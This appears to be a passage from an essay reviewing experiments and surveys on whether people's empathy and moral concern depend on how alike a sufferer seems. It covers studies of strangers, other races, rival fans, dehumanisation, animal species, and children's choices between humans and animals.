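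One could test that claim with a text-only chatbot whose manner and apparent distress stay the same for everyone. Some participants would be told that it has a human-like inner life, with tastes and memories like their own, and others that it feels just as much but in ways foreign to them. Researchers would ask how human-like and how capable of feeling each participant thought it was, then offer them the chance to give up some of their pay to spare it distress. If the two groups believed equally in its feelings but the first gave up more, imagined likeness would partly explain their concern. If both gave up the same amount, the defender would have to find another explanation. A further version could add a cartoon face and tell participants that it means nothing. If they then gave up more without changing their beliefs about the chatbot, the face would be having an effect that imagined likeness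 could not explain.

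## Experiments that vary how alike the sufferer is

Psychologists began running tests of this kind on people in the 1970s. They kept a stranger's appearance and suffering the same and changed only how similar to themselves observers believed the stranger was. Later experiments compared victims of different ages, species, races and teams. These differences are more realistic, but they make it harder to tell which one matters.

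### Telling people that a stranger is like them

In *Empathy and Altruism* (1975), Dennis Krebs had about sixty male students watch another young man at a roulette wheel. Krebs led some to believe that their personality test results were much like the other man's, and others that their results were very different. Some students also believed that he won money or received electric shocks depending on where the ball landed. Those who thought he was both like them and in pain had the strongest bodily reactions, such as changes in skin conductance, and said they felt worst while he waited for a shock. At the end, each student had to choose between helping himself at the other man's expense and helping the other man at his own. The students who had reacted most strongly were the most generous.

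A strong reaction could still have been the observer's own discomfort, which leaving might relieve just as well as helping. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Daniel Batson and colleagues tried to separate the wish to relieve this discomfort from concern for the sufferer. They showed 44 female students what looked like live video of "Elaine", a student who found her electric shocks very hard to bear, and then asked whether they would take her place. Half the participants had read a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests matched their own, and the rest had read one in which they clashed. Within each group, the researchers told half the participants that if they didn't help, they could leave soon, and told the other half that they would have to watch Elaine's remaining shocks.

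| Elaine's values and interests | Took her place when free to leave | Took her place when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Like the participant's | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Unlike the participant's | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

When participants had to keep watching, most helped whether or not they thought Elaine was like them. When they could leave, most of those who thought her unlike them left, while nearly all of those who thought her like them stayed to help. The groups are tiny, but a difference of ten helpers to two would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.002, Fisher's exact test). Those who stayed could have ended their own discomfort by leaving, so likeness seems to have affected compassion.

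This is close to the ideal result for the similarity account, because Elaine looked the same to everyone and suffered the same shocks. But the experiment had no group that knew nothing about her values. The clash in values may have made participants dislike her, in which case the experiment shows that people are less kind to those they dislike. Byrnes could also say that shared interests moved Elaine towards the "friend" setting in his circuit. Elaine was also a female student in both conditions, so her likeness to the participants varied very little. The rule that distinguishes between two students with different tastes need not be the one that distinguishes people from octopuses.

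### A student, a child, a dog and a puppy

In the 1981 experiment, Batson used likeness mainly as a convenient way to make people feel concern. He later doubted that likeness was the usual source of concern. Another possible source was nurturance, the inclination to care for the young and dependent, which he thought might extend from people's own children to strangers and animals. The two explanations make opposite predictions when the sufferer is dependent but unlike the observer.

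In *Similarity and Nurturance* (2005), Batson, David Lishner, Jennifer Cook and Stacey Sawyer tested these two possible sources of concern against each other. Undergraduates read about one of four patients recovering from a broken leg: another student, a small child, a grown dog or a puppy. They rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt more concern for the child, the dog and the puppy. If concern depended only on perceived similarity, the student would have received the most.

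Although the injury was the same, readers may have thought that the dog was worse off or more in need of help, because a student knows why her leg hurts and that it will heal, and a dog doesn't. That would explain the result without a special instinct for the young, but it wouldn't support the idea that likeness is the main cause.

Levin, Arluke and Irvine (2017), in *Are People More Disturbed by Dog or Human Suffering?*, found a similar pattern with a more violent story. They gave 256 American undergraduates a fictitious news report about the brutal beating of an infant, a 30-year-old adult, a puppy or a six-year-old dog. According to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, the students then rated how strongly they felt each of 16 emotions on a seven-point scale, and six of these emotions, such as "compassionate" and "moved", made up the measure of empathy.

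The victim's age had a reliable overall effect on students' empathy, but species did not. Students felt less empathy for the adult human than for any of the other three victims. Age mattered for the human victims but not for the dogs, which suggests that students saw grown dogs as dependent too. According to Faunalytics, Levin and colleagues think students saw the adult human as able to escape the attacker.

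The infant scored highest, significantly above the grown dog. Levin and colleagues suggest that vulnerability and likeness both contributed, because readers saw the infant and the puppy as equally helpless but the infant as more like themselves. That is possible, but the experiment did not measure perceived likeness separately. People may also simply value a human child's life more.

In both experiments, readers responded to the words "puppy" and "child" without seeing a picture of a face, so any innate response to infant features must have been triggered through learned associations. Both experiments also measured feelings about a story rather than behavior. A student who feels more for the dog may still save the man first if both are in danger.

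Another way to vary likeness is to use a sufferer whose body responds differently from the observer's. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?* (2010), Claus Lamm, Andrew Meltzoff and Jean Decety asked healthy people in a brain scanner to imagine the feelings of patients who, because of a neurological condition, felt pain from the soft touch of a cotton bud but none from a needle. Participants could do this even though their own experience was a bad guide. Regions that respond to one's own pain were active when they thought about a patient being touched softly. Regions involved in self-control and in telling oneself from others were also more active than when they thought about ordinary patients.

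Millidge's theory predicts that observers will first react according to their own experience, so the needle will look painful and the cotton bud won't. The extra activity suggests that participants did have to overcome some such reaction. But they could do so within seconds once they knew the facts, so a difference in bodies doesn't make empathy impossible. The difference here was smaller than it sounds, because the patients still felt pain and participants only had to learn what caused it.

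### Pain in a hand of another colour

Brain measurements can reveal reactions that people wouldn't admit to or don't notice. In *Do You Feel My Pain?* (2009), Xiaojing Xu and colleagues scanned 17 Chinese and 16 white students in China while they watched videos of Chinese and white faces. A needle pierced the cheek in some videos, and a cotton bud touched it in others. In both groups, the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions linked with empathy for pain, responded more strongly to pain in faces of the participant's own race. But when the researchers asked how much the needle hurt, participants gave similar answers for both races.

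The result has broadly held up. *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy*, a review by Han, describes stronger brain responses to the pain of people of one's own race, across several brain regions and several ethnic groups. But Han also co-wrote the 2009 paper, and most of these studies have at most a few dozen participants. They also leave the cause open, because for most people a face of another race is less like their own, less familiar and more likely to belong to a group they have learned to regard badly.

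When people watch a needle enter a stranger's hand, the nerve cells that control the same part of their own hand briefly become less excitable. In *Racial Bias Reduces Empathic Sensorimotor Resonance with Other-Race Pain*, Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010) measured this change with magnetic pulses to the brain. Black and white participants in Italy showed it when the hand in the video was of their own race, but not when it was of the other. They showed it again when the needle entered a hand that the researchers had coloured bright violet, a skin colour nobody could have learned to dislike.

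A violet hand looks stranger than any human hand, so strangeness alone can't have stopped participants from responding to the hand of the other race. Avenanti and colleagues concluded that people react to a stranger's pain by default and that racial bias interferes with this reaction. Bias interfered more in people who scored higher on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs each group with good and bad words. Participants' palms also sweated in response to every needle, whatever the colour of the hand. The sweating began later when the hand was of the other race, according to National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else’s pain*.

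On its own, this evidence would count against the similarity account, but a later brain-scanning experiment by an overlapping team had a different result. In *Their pain is not Our pain*, Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues showed the same kind of videos, including some of violet hands, to 14 white Italians and 13 black Africans living in Italy. They measured how far participants' pupils widened, scanned their brains, and asked them how similar each hand was to their own and how familiar it looked.

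| Measure | Own-race hand | Other-race hand | Violet hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated likeness to one's own hand | Highest | Low | Low |
| Rated familiarity | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Rated pain | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Widening of the pupils at pain | Greatest | Middle | Least |
| Left anterior insula's response to pain | Strongest | Weaker | Weaker |
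| Response to pain in part of the cingulate cortex | Strong | Strong | Weaker |

Participants' pupils and both brain regions responded less to the violet hand than to the hand of their own race, which suggests that learned prejudice isn't the only obstacle. Participants rated the violet hand and the other-race hand about equally unlike their own, so the two should have drawn equal responses if likeness decided the matter. Responses in the left insula fit that prediction, but those in the pupils and the cingulate cortex fit familiarity better. A difference in judged suffering doesn't explain the pattern, because participants thought the needle hurt all three hands about equally.

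Prejudice still seems to have played some part. People with more implicit bias had a larger gap between the left insula's responses to own-race and other-race pain. The correlation was 0.58, but with only 27 people the true value could plausibly be between about 0.25 and 0.8. When Azevedo and colleagues considered bias, likeness and familiarity together, only bias still predicted the gap. The gap itself is probably overestimated, because they selected this part of the insula for its stronger response to own-race pain.

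The two experiments may disagree because they measured different things. The magnetic pulses tested a reflex-like response in the system that controls the hand, while the insula and cingulate are more closely tied to how unpleasant a sight is. Azevedo and colleagues found little difference between hands in the brain's movement and touch regions, which is compatible with a reflex that extends to almost any hand and an emotional response that is more selective. This explanation is incomplete, because a reflex that extended to the violet hand in 2010 should also have extended to the other race's hand, and it didn't. The later experiment also had a design flaw, because each participant's violet hand was a recoloured hand of the other race and kept that race's shape.

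Several experiments have tried to change people's response to others' pain by changing who belongs to their group. The review *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes a 2012 study by Feng Sheng and Shihui Han that recorded Chinese participants' brain waves as they looked at faces in pain. An early wave was larger for Asian faces than for white ones. The wave for white faces grew when participants paid attention to what each person felt, or when the researchers put some of the white people on the participant's own team. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2018), also reported that arbitrary teams altered the racial difference in brain activity. But in *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues (2013) put people into mixed-race teams, and the bias towards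 their own race remained. A new team therefore weakens the bias only some of the time.

Long experience with people of another race may have a larger effect. In *Cultural Experiences Reduce Racial Bias in Neural Responses to Others' Suffering* (2013), Xiangyu Zuo and Shihui Han found that Chinese adults who had lived for years in Western countries responded about equally to pain in Asian and white people. Yuan Cao and colleagues reported in *Racial Bias in Neural Response to Others' Pain Is Reduced with Other-Race Contact* (2015) that Chinese students in Australia showed less bias if they met more people of other races in daily life. People with little bias may seek out more contact, so neither study proves that contact reduced the bias. But a rule that compares others with one's own appearance gives no reason to expect bias to vary with contact, because contact doesn't change one's own appearance.

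### The other side in a conflict

Changing the sufferer's race changes what the observer sees, but a political label can be changed while the picture stays the same. In *Adolescents Growing up amidst Intractable Conflict Attenuate Brain Response to Pain of Outgroup* (2016), Jonathan Levy and colleagues showed about 80 Jewish-Israeli and Arab-Palestinian adolescents pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, and used a label to indicate which side the injured person belonged to. Sensors around the head recorded the magnetic activity of the participants' brains, which shows the timing of a response far more precisely than a blood-flow scan.

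At first, the brain region that processes touch responded to the pain of people on both sides of the conflict. A later response appeared only when the injured person was on the participant's own side. The gap between the two sides in this later response was larger in adolescents who behaved with more hostility when they met someone from the other side, and in those with uncompromising views about the conflict.

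Millidge cites this study for his view that people learn to suppress an automatic response to an enemy's pain, and Levy and colleagues interpret it in much the same way. The recordings don't prove that people suppress anything, since the extra response to one's own side could come from closer attention to friends. Either way, the first reaction did not depend on the victim's group, but a later process did. That process depended on the group label, because the hands and feet of the two sides did not differ systematically.

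The first reaction, in the touch region, is also less informative about kindness, because it may mean only that the viewer has recognised an injury.

### Learning that another's fortune matters

If people feel less concern for someone because he belongs to another group, good experiences with that group might restore it. In *How Learning Shapes the Empathic Brain* (2016), Grit Hein and colleagues first scanned the brains of men in Switzerland as they watched members of their own national group and of another receive painful shocks. The participants were then due to receive shocks themselves, but another person could give up money to spare them. This person came from the other group for some participants and from their own group for the rest. Helpers from both groups gave up the money equally often.

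When someone from the other group helped a participant, the participant's anterior insula produced a prediction error, which signals a gap between what a person expected and what happened. The larger this signal was, the more the insula's response to pain in the other group rose afterwards, even though the person in pain was not the one who had helped. After surprisingly few acts of help, experience with one individual had changed the response to others of the same kind, as it did in the rats that shared a cage with one Long-Evans.

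The experiment involved only a few dozen men and measured the insula's response shortly after the help, so it doesn't show how long the change would last. It also doesn't show that the men would give anything up for the other group. Still, neither the helpers nor the strangers had come to look more like the participants. Only the participants' expectations of them had changed. A defender of the similarity account could say that a generous stranger seems more like oneself. That claim would need to be tested, and it is at least as plausible that people come to like a stranger first and then see him as more like themselves.

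Leor Hackel's group at the University of Southern California looked for an even simpler kind of learning. They thought people might come to link reward with another person's state of mind, as a dog learns to link a bell with food. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants saw a cartoon character have good and bad experiences, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, they gained or lost something themselves. Some participants gained after the character was happy, and others gained after it was unhappy.

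Participants then saw the same character in new scenes, without rewards. Wachtel explains in *How the Brain Learns to Care* that those who had gained when the character was happy reported more empathy and worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and choosing the card the character preferred sometimes meant losing points. Those who had learned to link the character's happiness with gain were more likely to choose the preferred card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

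People often live with others whose fortunes they share. When a father comes home pleased with his day, for example, his children have a better evening. Byrnes objects that ordinary learning should remove any pleasure in Ahmed's meal, but when something good follows another person's happiness, ordinary learning would strengthen the pleasure taken in it. When one person's gain is the other's loss, the same process should produce spite.

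The new scenes rule out the simplest explanation, that participants had learned to like a particular smile or picture. Participants had apparently come to value the character's happiness, whatever its cause. If so, people could in principle learn to value the happiness of any being whose happiness they can recognise, however little it resembles them. But the character was a cartoon human, and the experiments did not test whether people would learn to value the happiness of an insect or a machine.

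It is also unclear whether this is compassion or the kind of habit Byrnes expects people to drop once it is no longer rewarded. The effect outlasted the payments, but the experiments don't show whether it would last for months. The choices also involved points rather than real hardship, and participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to side with the character.

Felt closeness can result from empathy. In *Connected in bad times and in good times*, women watched another person receive painful stimulation, often at first and rarely later. They felt closer to her during the first part, and the closeness persisted through the second. A mathematical model of learning suggested that her pain increased this closeness and her relief then maintained it. Studies that ask people how close or similar they feel to someone after watching her suffer are therefore harder to interpret,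 because empathy may have caused the feeling that is supposed to explain it. Azevedo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their ratings, which can't show whether likeness made participants sort the hands into groups or the other way round.

### A beetle's interests, and animals described as human

Experimenters can vary likeness much more widely by using animals. In *Empathy-Related Responses to Moving Film Stimuli Depicting Human and Non-Human Animal Targets in Negative Circumstances* (2008), Holly Westbury and David Neumann showed participants film clips of humans, other primates, four-legged mammals and birds in distress. Participants reported more empathy for species closer to humans, and their skin's electrical response to those species was also greater. This is roughly the ranking that Decaeneus described. But the species in the clips still differed in their faces and in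 how they showed pain.

Susan Opotow avoided some of that difficulty by using only one unappealing species. For *Animals and the Scope of Justice* (1993), she had high-school students read about a beetle whose habitat people wanted to use. Different versions of the text varied how similar the beetle seemed to humans, how useful it was to them, and how severe its conflict with them was. She then asked questions that had more to do with the moral circle than with sympathy: whether fairness applied to the beetle, whether it should get a share of the community's resources, and whether the students would make sacrifices for it.

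Students were more willing to include the beetle when it was useful and less willing when the conflict was severe. In Opotow's account, the beetle's likeness to humans helped it when little was at stake but could count against it in a severe conflict. One possible reason is that a creature with needs like ours competes for the same things. A simple rule that generosity rises in proportion to likeness can't explain an effect that changes with the circumstances. Differences in cuteness can't explain the results either, because the species was the same throughout.

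In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues compared the effects of describing animals as like humans and humans as like animals, two ways of expressing the same similarity. One of their three studies looked at which comparison people made naturally, and the other two led people to make one or the other. Describing animals as like humans increased concern for animals and reduced speciesism, the tendency to give a being's interests less weight because of its species. Describing humans as like animals had neither effect. In the third study, describing animals as like humans also increased concern for marginalised groups of people.

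If concern depended on the overall amount of likeness, both descriptions should have raised it. A better explanation is that people transfer qualities from the familiar member of a comparison to the other. Thinking of a pig as like a person means crediting it with a person's feelings and intelligence, whereas thinking of a person as like a pig brings to mind bodies and appetites, which give people no reason to care more about pigs. On this reading, the belief that animals have minds raised concern, and likeness was one way to produce that belief. People who eat an animal have reasons to resist believing that it has a mind.

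These experiments again measured opinions. People can agree that animals deserve more concern without giving anything up at the time, and those who have just written about how animals are like humans may feel they ought to agree.

### Seeing people as less than human

On the similarity account, a natural explanation for cruelty between people is that the cruel have stopped seeing their victims as human. Psychologists call this dehumanisation, and some evidence supports it. For *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (2006), Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of 22 students as they looked at pictures of different social groups. A region that is usually active when people think about others' minds responded less to pictures of homeless people and drug addicts than to pictures of other groups. But the region's activity is only indirect evidence of what the students thought, and people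 can fail to think about someone's mind without believing that he doesn't have one.

In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Nour Kteily and colleagues asked people more directly. They showed them the familiar drawing of an ape turning by stages into an upright man and had them place various groups along it. Many placed groups such as Arabs or Muslims well below their own. The lower people placed a group relative to their own, the more they tended to support harsh policies against it, even after the researchers controlled for how much they disliked the group. The placements evidently captured something that ordinary ratings of dislike did not, even if some people used the scale simply to insult a group.

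Critics accept that people compare enemies to rats and lice but doubt that they literally see enemies that way. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), Harriet Over points out that propaganda also calls its targets traitors, criminals and conspirators, words that apply only to humans. People also compare those they love to animals, as when parents call a child a monkey. And torturers often humiliate their victims, which makes sense only if the victims can feel ashamed. The philosopher Kate Manne argues similarly in *Down Girl* (2017) that much hostility towards women depends on seeing them as human, since only a human can be disloyal or owe someone respect.

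Many experiments test whether people attribute fewer human qualities to another group, but most of the qualities on their lists are attractive, which makes it hard to tell dehumanization from dislike. Florence Enock and colleagues added unattractive human qualities in *No Convincing Evidence Outgroups Are Denied Uniquely Human Characteristics* (2021). Participants attributed more of the attractive qualities to their own group and more of the unattractive ones to the other. Dislike would produce this pattern even if participants saw both groups as equally human.

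Jeroen Vaes, Maria Paola Paladino and Nick Haslam replied to Over in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* (2021). They argue that dehumanisation comes in degrees and can be subtle, so people can dehumanise a victim without believing that the victim belongs to another species. This answers some of Over's objections, but it weakens the claim and makes dehumanisation harder to distinguish from ordinary contempt.

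One historical study suggests that both sides may be right about different periods. In *Dehumanization and Mass Violence* (2022), Alexander Landry and colleagues analysed the words for mental states in Nazi propaganda. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists credited Jews with less and less capacity for human experience. After the killing had begun, they credited Jews with more capacity to plan and intend, which is how people describe a dangerous enemy rather than vermin.

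An experiment by Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham may explain such a mixture. In *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence* (2017), they found that dehumanising a victim made people more willing to harm the victim as a means to something else, such as money, but not more willing to do so because they thought the victim deserved it. Punishment has a point only if the victim can understand and suffer. Denying that victims are like us may therefore make it easier to use them, but some of the worst cruelty depends on recognising that likeness.

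### Pleasure at a rival's pain

Fans of rival sports teams are often alike in nearly everything but the team they support, which makes them useful for testing whether likeness is enough for empathy. In *Neural Responses to Ingroup and Outgroup Members' Suffering Predict Individual Differences in Costly Helping* (2010), Hein and colleagues scanned 16 male football fans while they watched a fan of their own team or of a rival receive painful shocks. According to *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, the left anterior insula responded more to a fellow fan's pain, and its activity was associated with a greater willingness to take on some of that pain. A rival's pain occurred alongside activity in the right ventral striatum, an area that includes the nucleus accumbens and is associated with pleasure.

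For *Us Versus Them* (2011), Mina Cikara and colleagues scanned 18 devoted fans of two rival American baseball teams, the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees. They also asked the fans how much pleasure they felt, because activity in the ventral striatum doesn't prove enjoyment, just as it didn't prove concern in the rats. Fans reported pleasure when the rival team failed, even against a third team, and their ventral striatum was more active. Those with the strongest response there also said they would be more likely to heckle, threaten or hit a rival fan.

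These results favour Byrnes's version of the enemy response over suppression. Millidge's basic mechanism doesn't explain them, because spillover from one's own pain can vary in strength, but reversing it would require some further process.

Real fans may still think the other side's supporters are a different sort of person. Cikara and colleagues largely ruled this out in *Their Pain Gives Us Pleasure* (2014) by assigning participants to competing teams. Participants felt less empathy for members of the other team and some pleasure at their misfortunes, including ones that had nothing to do with the contest. When the researchers added people who belonged to neither team, they found that the gap came more from hostility to the other team than from special warmth towards one's own.

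Making each team look less like a unified group weakened the bias, although the people in the teams were no more alike than before. Telling participants that the other team had fallen behind or was no longer a threat did not remove the bias.

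## Surveys of which beings people care about

Surveys can cover far more kinds of being than experiments with dogs, beetles or football fans, which compare a few victims at a time. One survey provides the best evidence so far for a rule of likeness. Others ask people which beings belong in their moral circle, or have them choose whom to save from drowning.

### Fifty-two species in photographs

In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) analysed the answers of 2,347 European adults who were shown pairs of photographs from a set of 52 species: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. Each species appeared in four photographs of different adults, with no name or description. Each volunteer judged 22 pairs and answered the same question every time. Some were asked which organism's feelings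 or emotions they felt better able to understand, and others were asked which they would spare first if both were in danger of death. Miralles and colleagues call the first answer empathy and the second compassion.

A species' score is the share of its pairs in which people chose it. Scores ran from 0.12 to 0.91 on the empathy question and from 0.08 to 0.79 on the compassion question. The team compared them with divergence time, how long ago a species' lineage split from ours. That split was 6.7 million years ago for chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion years ago for plants. Both scores fell steeply as divergence time rose, then levelled off at roughly 600 million years. The published statistics imply that the fitted curves account for at least 84 per cent of the variation between species in empathy and at least 61 per cent in compassion.

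That is an unusually close fit for a psychological survey. The result also agrees with Millidge's prediction that empathy varies by degrees. Miralles and colleagues found no sudden drop between land vertebrates and fish, or between animals with and without backbones, although ethical rules and laws often distinguish between these groups.

A few species departed from the pattern, mostly on the question of whom to spare. The tick scored far lower than its relatives. The oak scored much higher than the other plants, although people found its feelings just as hard to understand. The great white shark also scored high for an animal so dangerous and so distant from us. Miralles and colleagues suspect that ethical views and knowledge of each species influence the choice of whom to spare, and volunteers' diets did affect that choice more than the empathy answers. They also say that people hesitated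 longer over whom to spare, but the times they report are longer for the empathy question.

Every pair had one winner, so the average score would be about 0.5 whether volunteers cared a great deal about all 52 species or hardly at all about any. The scores therefore rank the species but don't measure how much volunteers care about a fish or a beetle. Volunteers also chose humans less often than one might expect. No species scored above 0.79 on the compassion question, so volunteers must have passed over the human in at least a fifth of the pairs that included one.

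### What relatedness stands in for

Volunteers can't see divergence time in a photograph, so they must have been responding to something visible or to something they believed about the organism. Miralles and colleagues propose that people recognise some outward features as matching human ones, and that these features trigger mental processes normally used in relations between humans. Ragusa's review, *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (2025), gives a similar explanation based on faces, eyes, voices and movements, with culture reinforcing the effect. Both explanations are closer to Byrnes's cue account than to the idea that the brain measures overall likeness to itself.

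The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because divergence time was the only property of the species that the team analysed. The team left out species or photographs to address some of the rival explanations, and did not measure the others.

| Rival explanation | What the survey did about it | Could it separate this from relatedness? |
|---|---|---|
| Infant features | Showed only adults | Partly, since some adult animals also have large eyes and round heads |
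| Breeding to suit human taste | Left out domestic species | Yes |
| Familiarity | Avoided some famous species, for example by using a beluga instead of a bottlenose dolphin | Only partly |
| Eyes, face and head | Did not measure them | No |
| Body size | Did not measure it | No |
| Apparent ability to feel | Did not measure it separately | No |
| Danger to people | Did not measure it | No |

A few of the species look less like us than their ancestry would suggest. Sea squirts are closer relatives of ours than beetles or spiders are, but an adult sea squirt looks like a small bag fixed to a rock. Sea squirts scored about as low on empathy as jellyfish and plants. Starfish and their relatives, which have no obvious front end, did no better. So when ancestry and appearance conflict, appearance seems to matter more. The levelling off may have the same cause, because most of the organisms beyond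 that point have no head. Miralles and colleagues warn that they can't place the turning point precisely.

Perceived likeness and simple cues both remain possible explanations, because an animal with a head and two eyes looks more like a person and also has more of the features that might trigger care. To separate them, researchers could ask one group of people to rate each photograph for eyes, size, familiarity, danger and resemblance to humans, then test which ratings predict another group's choices among equally distant species. The set already includes a cuttlefish, a snail, a scallop, an earthworm, a beetle, a shrimp, a spider and a tick, which all have the same divergence time from us, so relatedness can't explain any difference in people's choices among them.

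The empathy question is also hard to interpret because it is about whose feelings a person can understand, and someone who thinks that an oak has no feelings will hardly ever choose the oak. A low score may therefore mean that people think an organism feels nothing, or that they can't read its feelings, rather than that they recognise its feelings and are unmoved by them.

The explanation in terms of human social responses also has to fit the finding stated in the title of a later paper, *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings mostly differs for humans* (2022). If people respond to apes with the same processes they use for humans, one might expect the difference to extend to apes. But these are people's ratings of their own abilities, so they are weak evidence about how the brain works. The effects of culture are also uncertain, and CNRS (2022), the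 French national research organisation, still listed ethnic variation and childhood development as open questions for this line of work.

### Who seems able to feel

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied one of the missing explanations, a being's apparent ability to feel, in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). More than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters online, including a baby, an adult, a dog, a frog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot, and judged which was more capable of such things as pain, fear, self-control and planning. Their answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (hunger, pain, joy and other feelings) and agency (thought, planning and self-control). People credited the frog with much more experience than the robot.

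Respondents also said which character it would be more painful to harm. Their answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. How much a character seems to feel is therefore a good predictor of people's reluctance to harm it, but it's unclear which comes first, because people may also credit feelings to creatures they are already fond of.

In *Cruel Nature* (2014), Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin reported four studies in which people gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, whatever the animals' capacity to feel or think. People seemed to object mainly to harm to humans, and the disposition mattered more than the ability to act on it. This could explain why volunteers were ready to let the tick die, but not why the great white shark fared better. Miralles and colleagues point out that the shark and the oak are both large, and that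 large size is known to increase people's liking for vertebrates.

These results help to answer the argument from microbes. Decaeneus took people's indifference to microbes as the extreme case of a rule that people are less kind to beings less like themselves. Miralles and colleagues left out anything too small to see, so their photographs provide no direct evidence about microbes. But bacteria have no nerve cells and show no recognisable sign of pain or fear, so people may ignore them simply because nothing suggests that they feel.

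Suppose that a person's concern for a being is p × w, where p is how likely they think it is that the being can feel, and w is the weight they give to its feelings. A rule of likeness is a claim about w. If people are certain that microbes can't feel, p is zero and so is their concern, whatever w is, so their indifference to microbes isn't evidence about w. That indifference also isn't a false negative, in the sense introduced earlier, if microbes really feel nothing.

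The informative cases are beings that plainly seem to feel but are very unlike us. According to Ragusa, people's compassion and respect often grow when they learn that octopuses are clever, that bees work together or that fish look after their young. The animals themselves don't change, so the difference must come from people's beliefs about them. But these discoveries also make an animal seem more like a person, so p and w may both rise. A cleaner test would be to persuade people that an organism can suffer without making it seem human in any other way.

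The formula is too simple to explain the oak, which did better than its relatives even though presumably few people thought it would suffer. People may want to save a large old tree because it is beautiful or hard to replace, and that kind of concern isn't compassion.

People also judge whether something can feel partly by how much it resembles them. Resemblance may therefore affect concern indirectly, as evidence of feeling, and better evidence could correct the judgment. An AGI that copied this pattern of concern would treat humans as humans treat microbes only if it doubted that humans feel anything. Pigs are a more worrying comparison, because most people accept that pigs feel pain but still give their interests little weight.

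### A monkey as clever as a person

In *Humans First* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that most adults usually chose to save a human over an animal, even when the animal had equal or greater mental capacities. This suggests that they did not give equal weight to equal feelings and abilities in humans and animals. They still gave some weight to higher capacities when everything else was equal.

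The same team asked what kind of preference this was. Many participants thought every creature should put its own species first, so that a chimpanzee should favour chimpanzees, which matches the "like me" reading of Decaeneus's rule. Others regarded humans as more valuable than animals from anyone's point of view, which matches a rule about humans as a kind. The survey recorded considered opinions, so it doesn't show which rule, if either, human instincts follow.

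*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to children. Its participants were 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, roughly half of them aged six to ten. They heard a story in which a magical snowfall had made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally and could look after themselves. Participants then chose to save the passengers of one of two sinking boats, or said they couldn't decide. In this table, −1 means everyone saved the person, +1 means everyone saved the monkey, and 0 means an even split.

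| The two passengers | American adults | American children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person, less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person, equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person, equally unclever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less clever person, clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
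| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults kept at least four-fifths of their preference for the person when the monkey was just as clever, so by this measure most of that preference did not depend on intelligence or the capacity to feel. Little of it remained when the monkey was cleverer than the person. Taken separately, neither country's adult average in the last two rows differs reliably from an even split. Caviola's earlier work found a stronger preference for humans when the animal had the advantage, so speciesism may be easier to outweigh than that work suggested.

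Any preference for humans that remains when minds are equal could still be a response to likeness, since a person looks more like the participant than a monkey does. It could also come from group loyalty or a learned moral rule. Caviola and colleagues did not control for life expectancy, well-being or resemblance to humans. They also mention disgust, which *How children and adults value different animal lives* (2021) examined in judgements about animals. Adults may not fully believe a story about intelligent monkeys, and some probably still pictured the person as having a family.

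### Children and two sinking boats

An earlier study used real animals in place of magical ones. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults whether to save a boat carrying one or more humans or a boat carrying dogs or pigs. The numbers on each side ranged from one to a hundred. With one passenger in each boat, the answers were:

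| Choice | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, human or dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, human or dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, human or pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, human or pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When the choice was between saving one human and saving a hundred dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. According to the paper's summary, almost all adults saved the human, which overstates the result for dogs. The difference between children and adults remained when there was only one individual on each side, and when the researchers excluded children who had, for example, saved ten plates instead of a person, so the children weren't just choosing the larger number.

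Different beliefs about minds don't explain the gap between children and adults either. Children rated the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs, and their capacity to feel, much as adults did. Within each age group, people who saw a larger difference in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more, but beliefs about feeling did not reliably predict their choices. Feeling may still matter to those choices, since nearly everyone accepts that dogs, pigs and people can feel and the ratings therefore had little room to vary.

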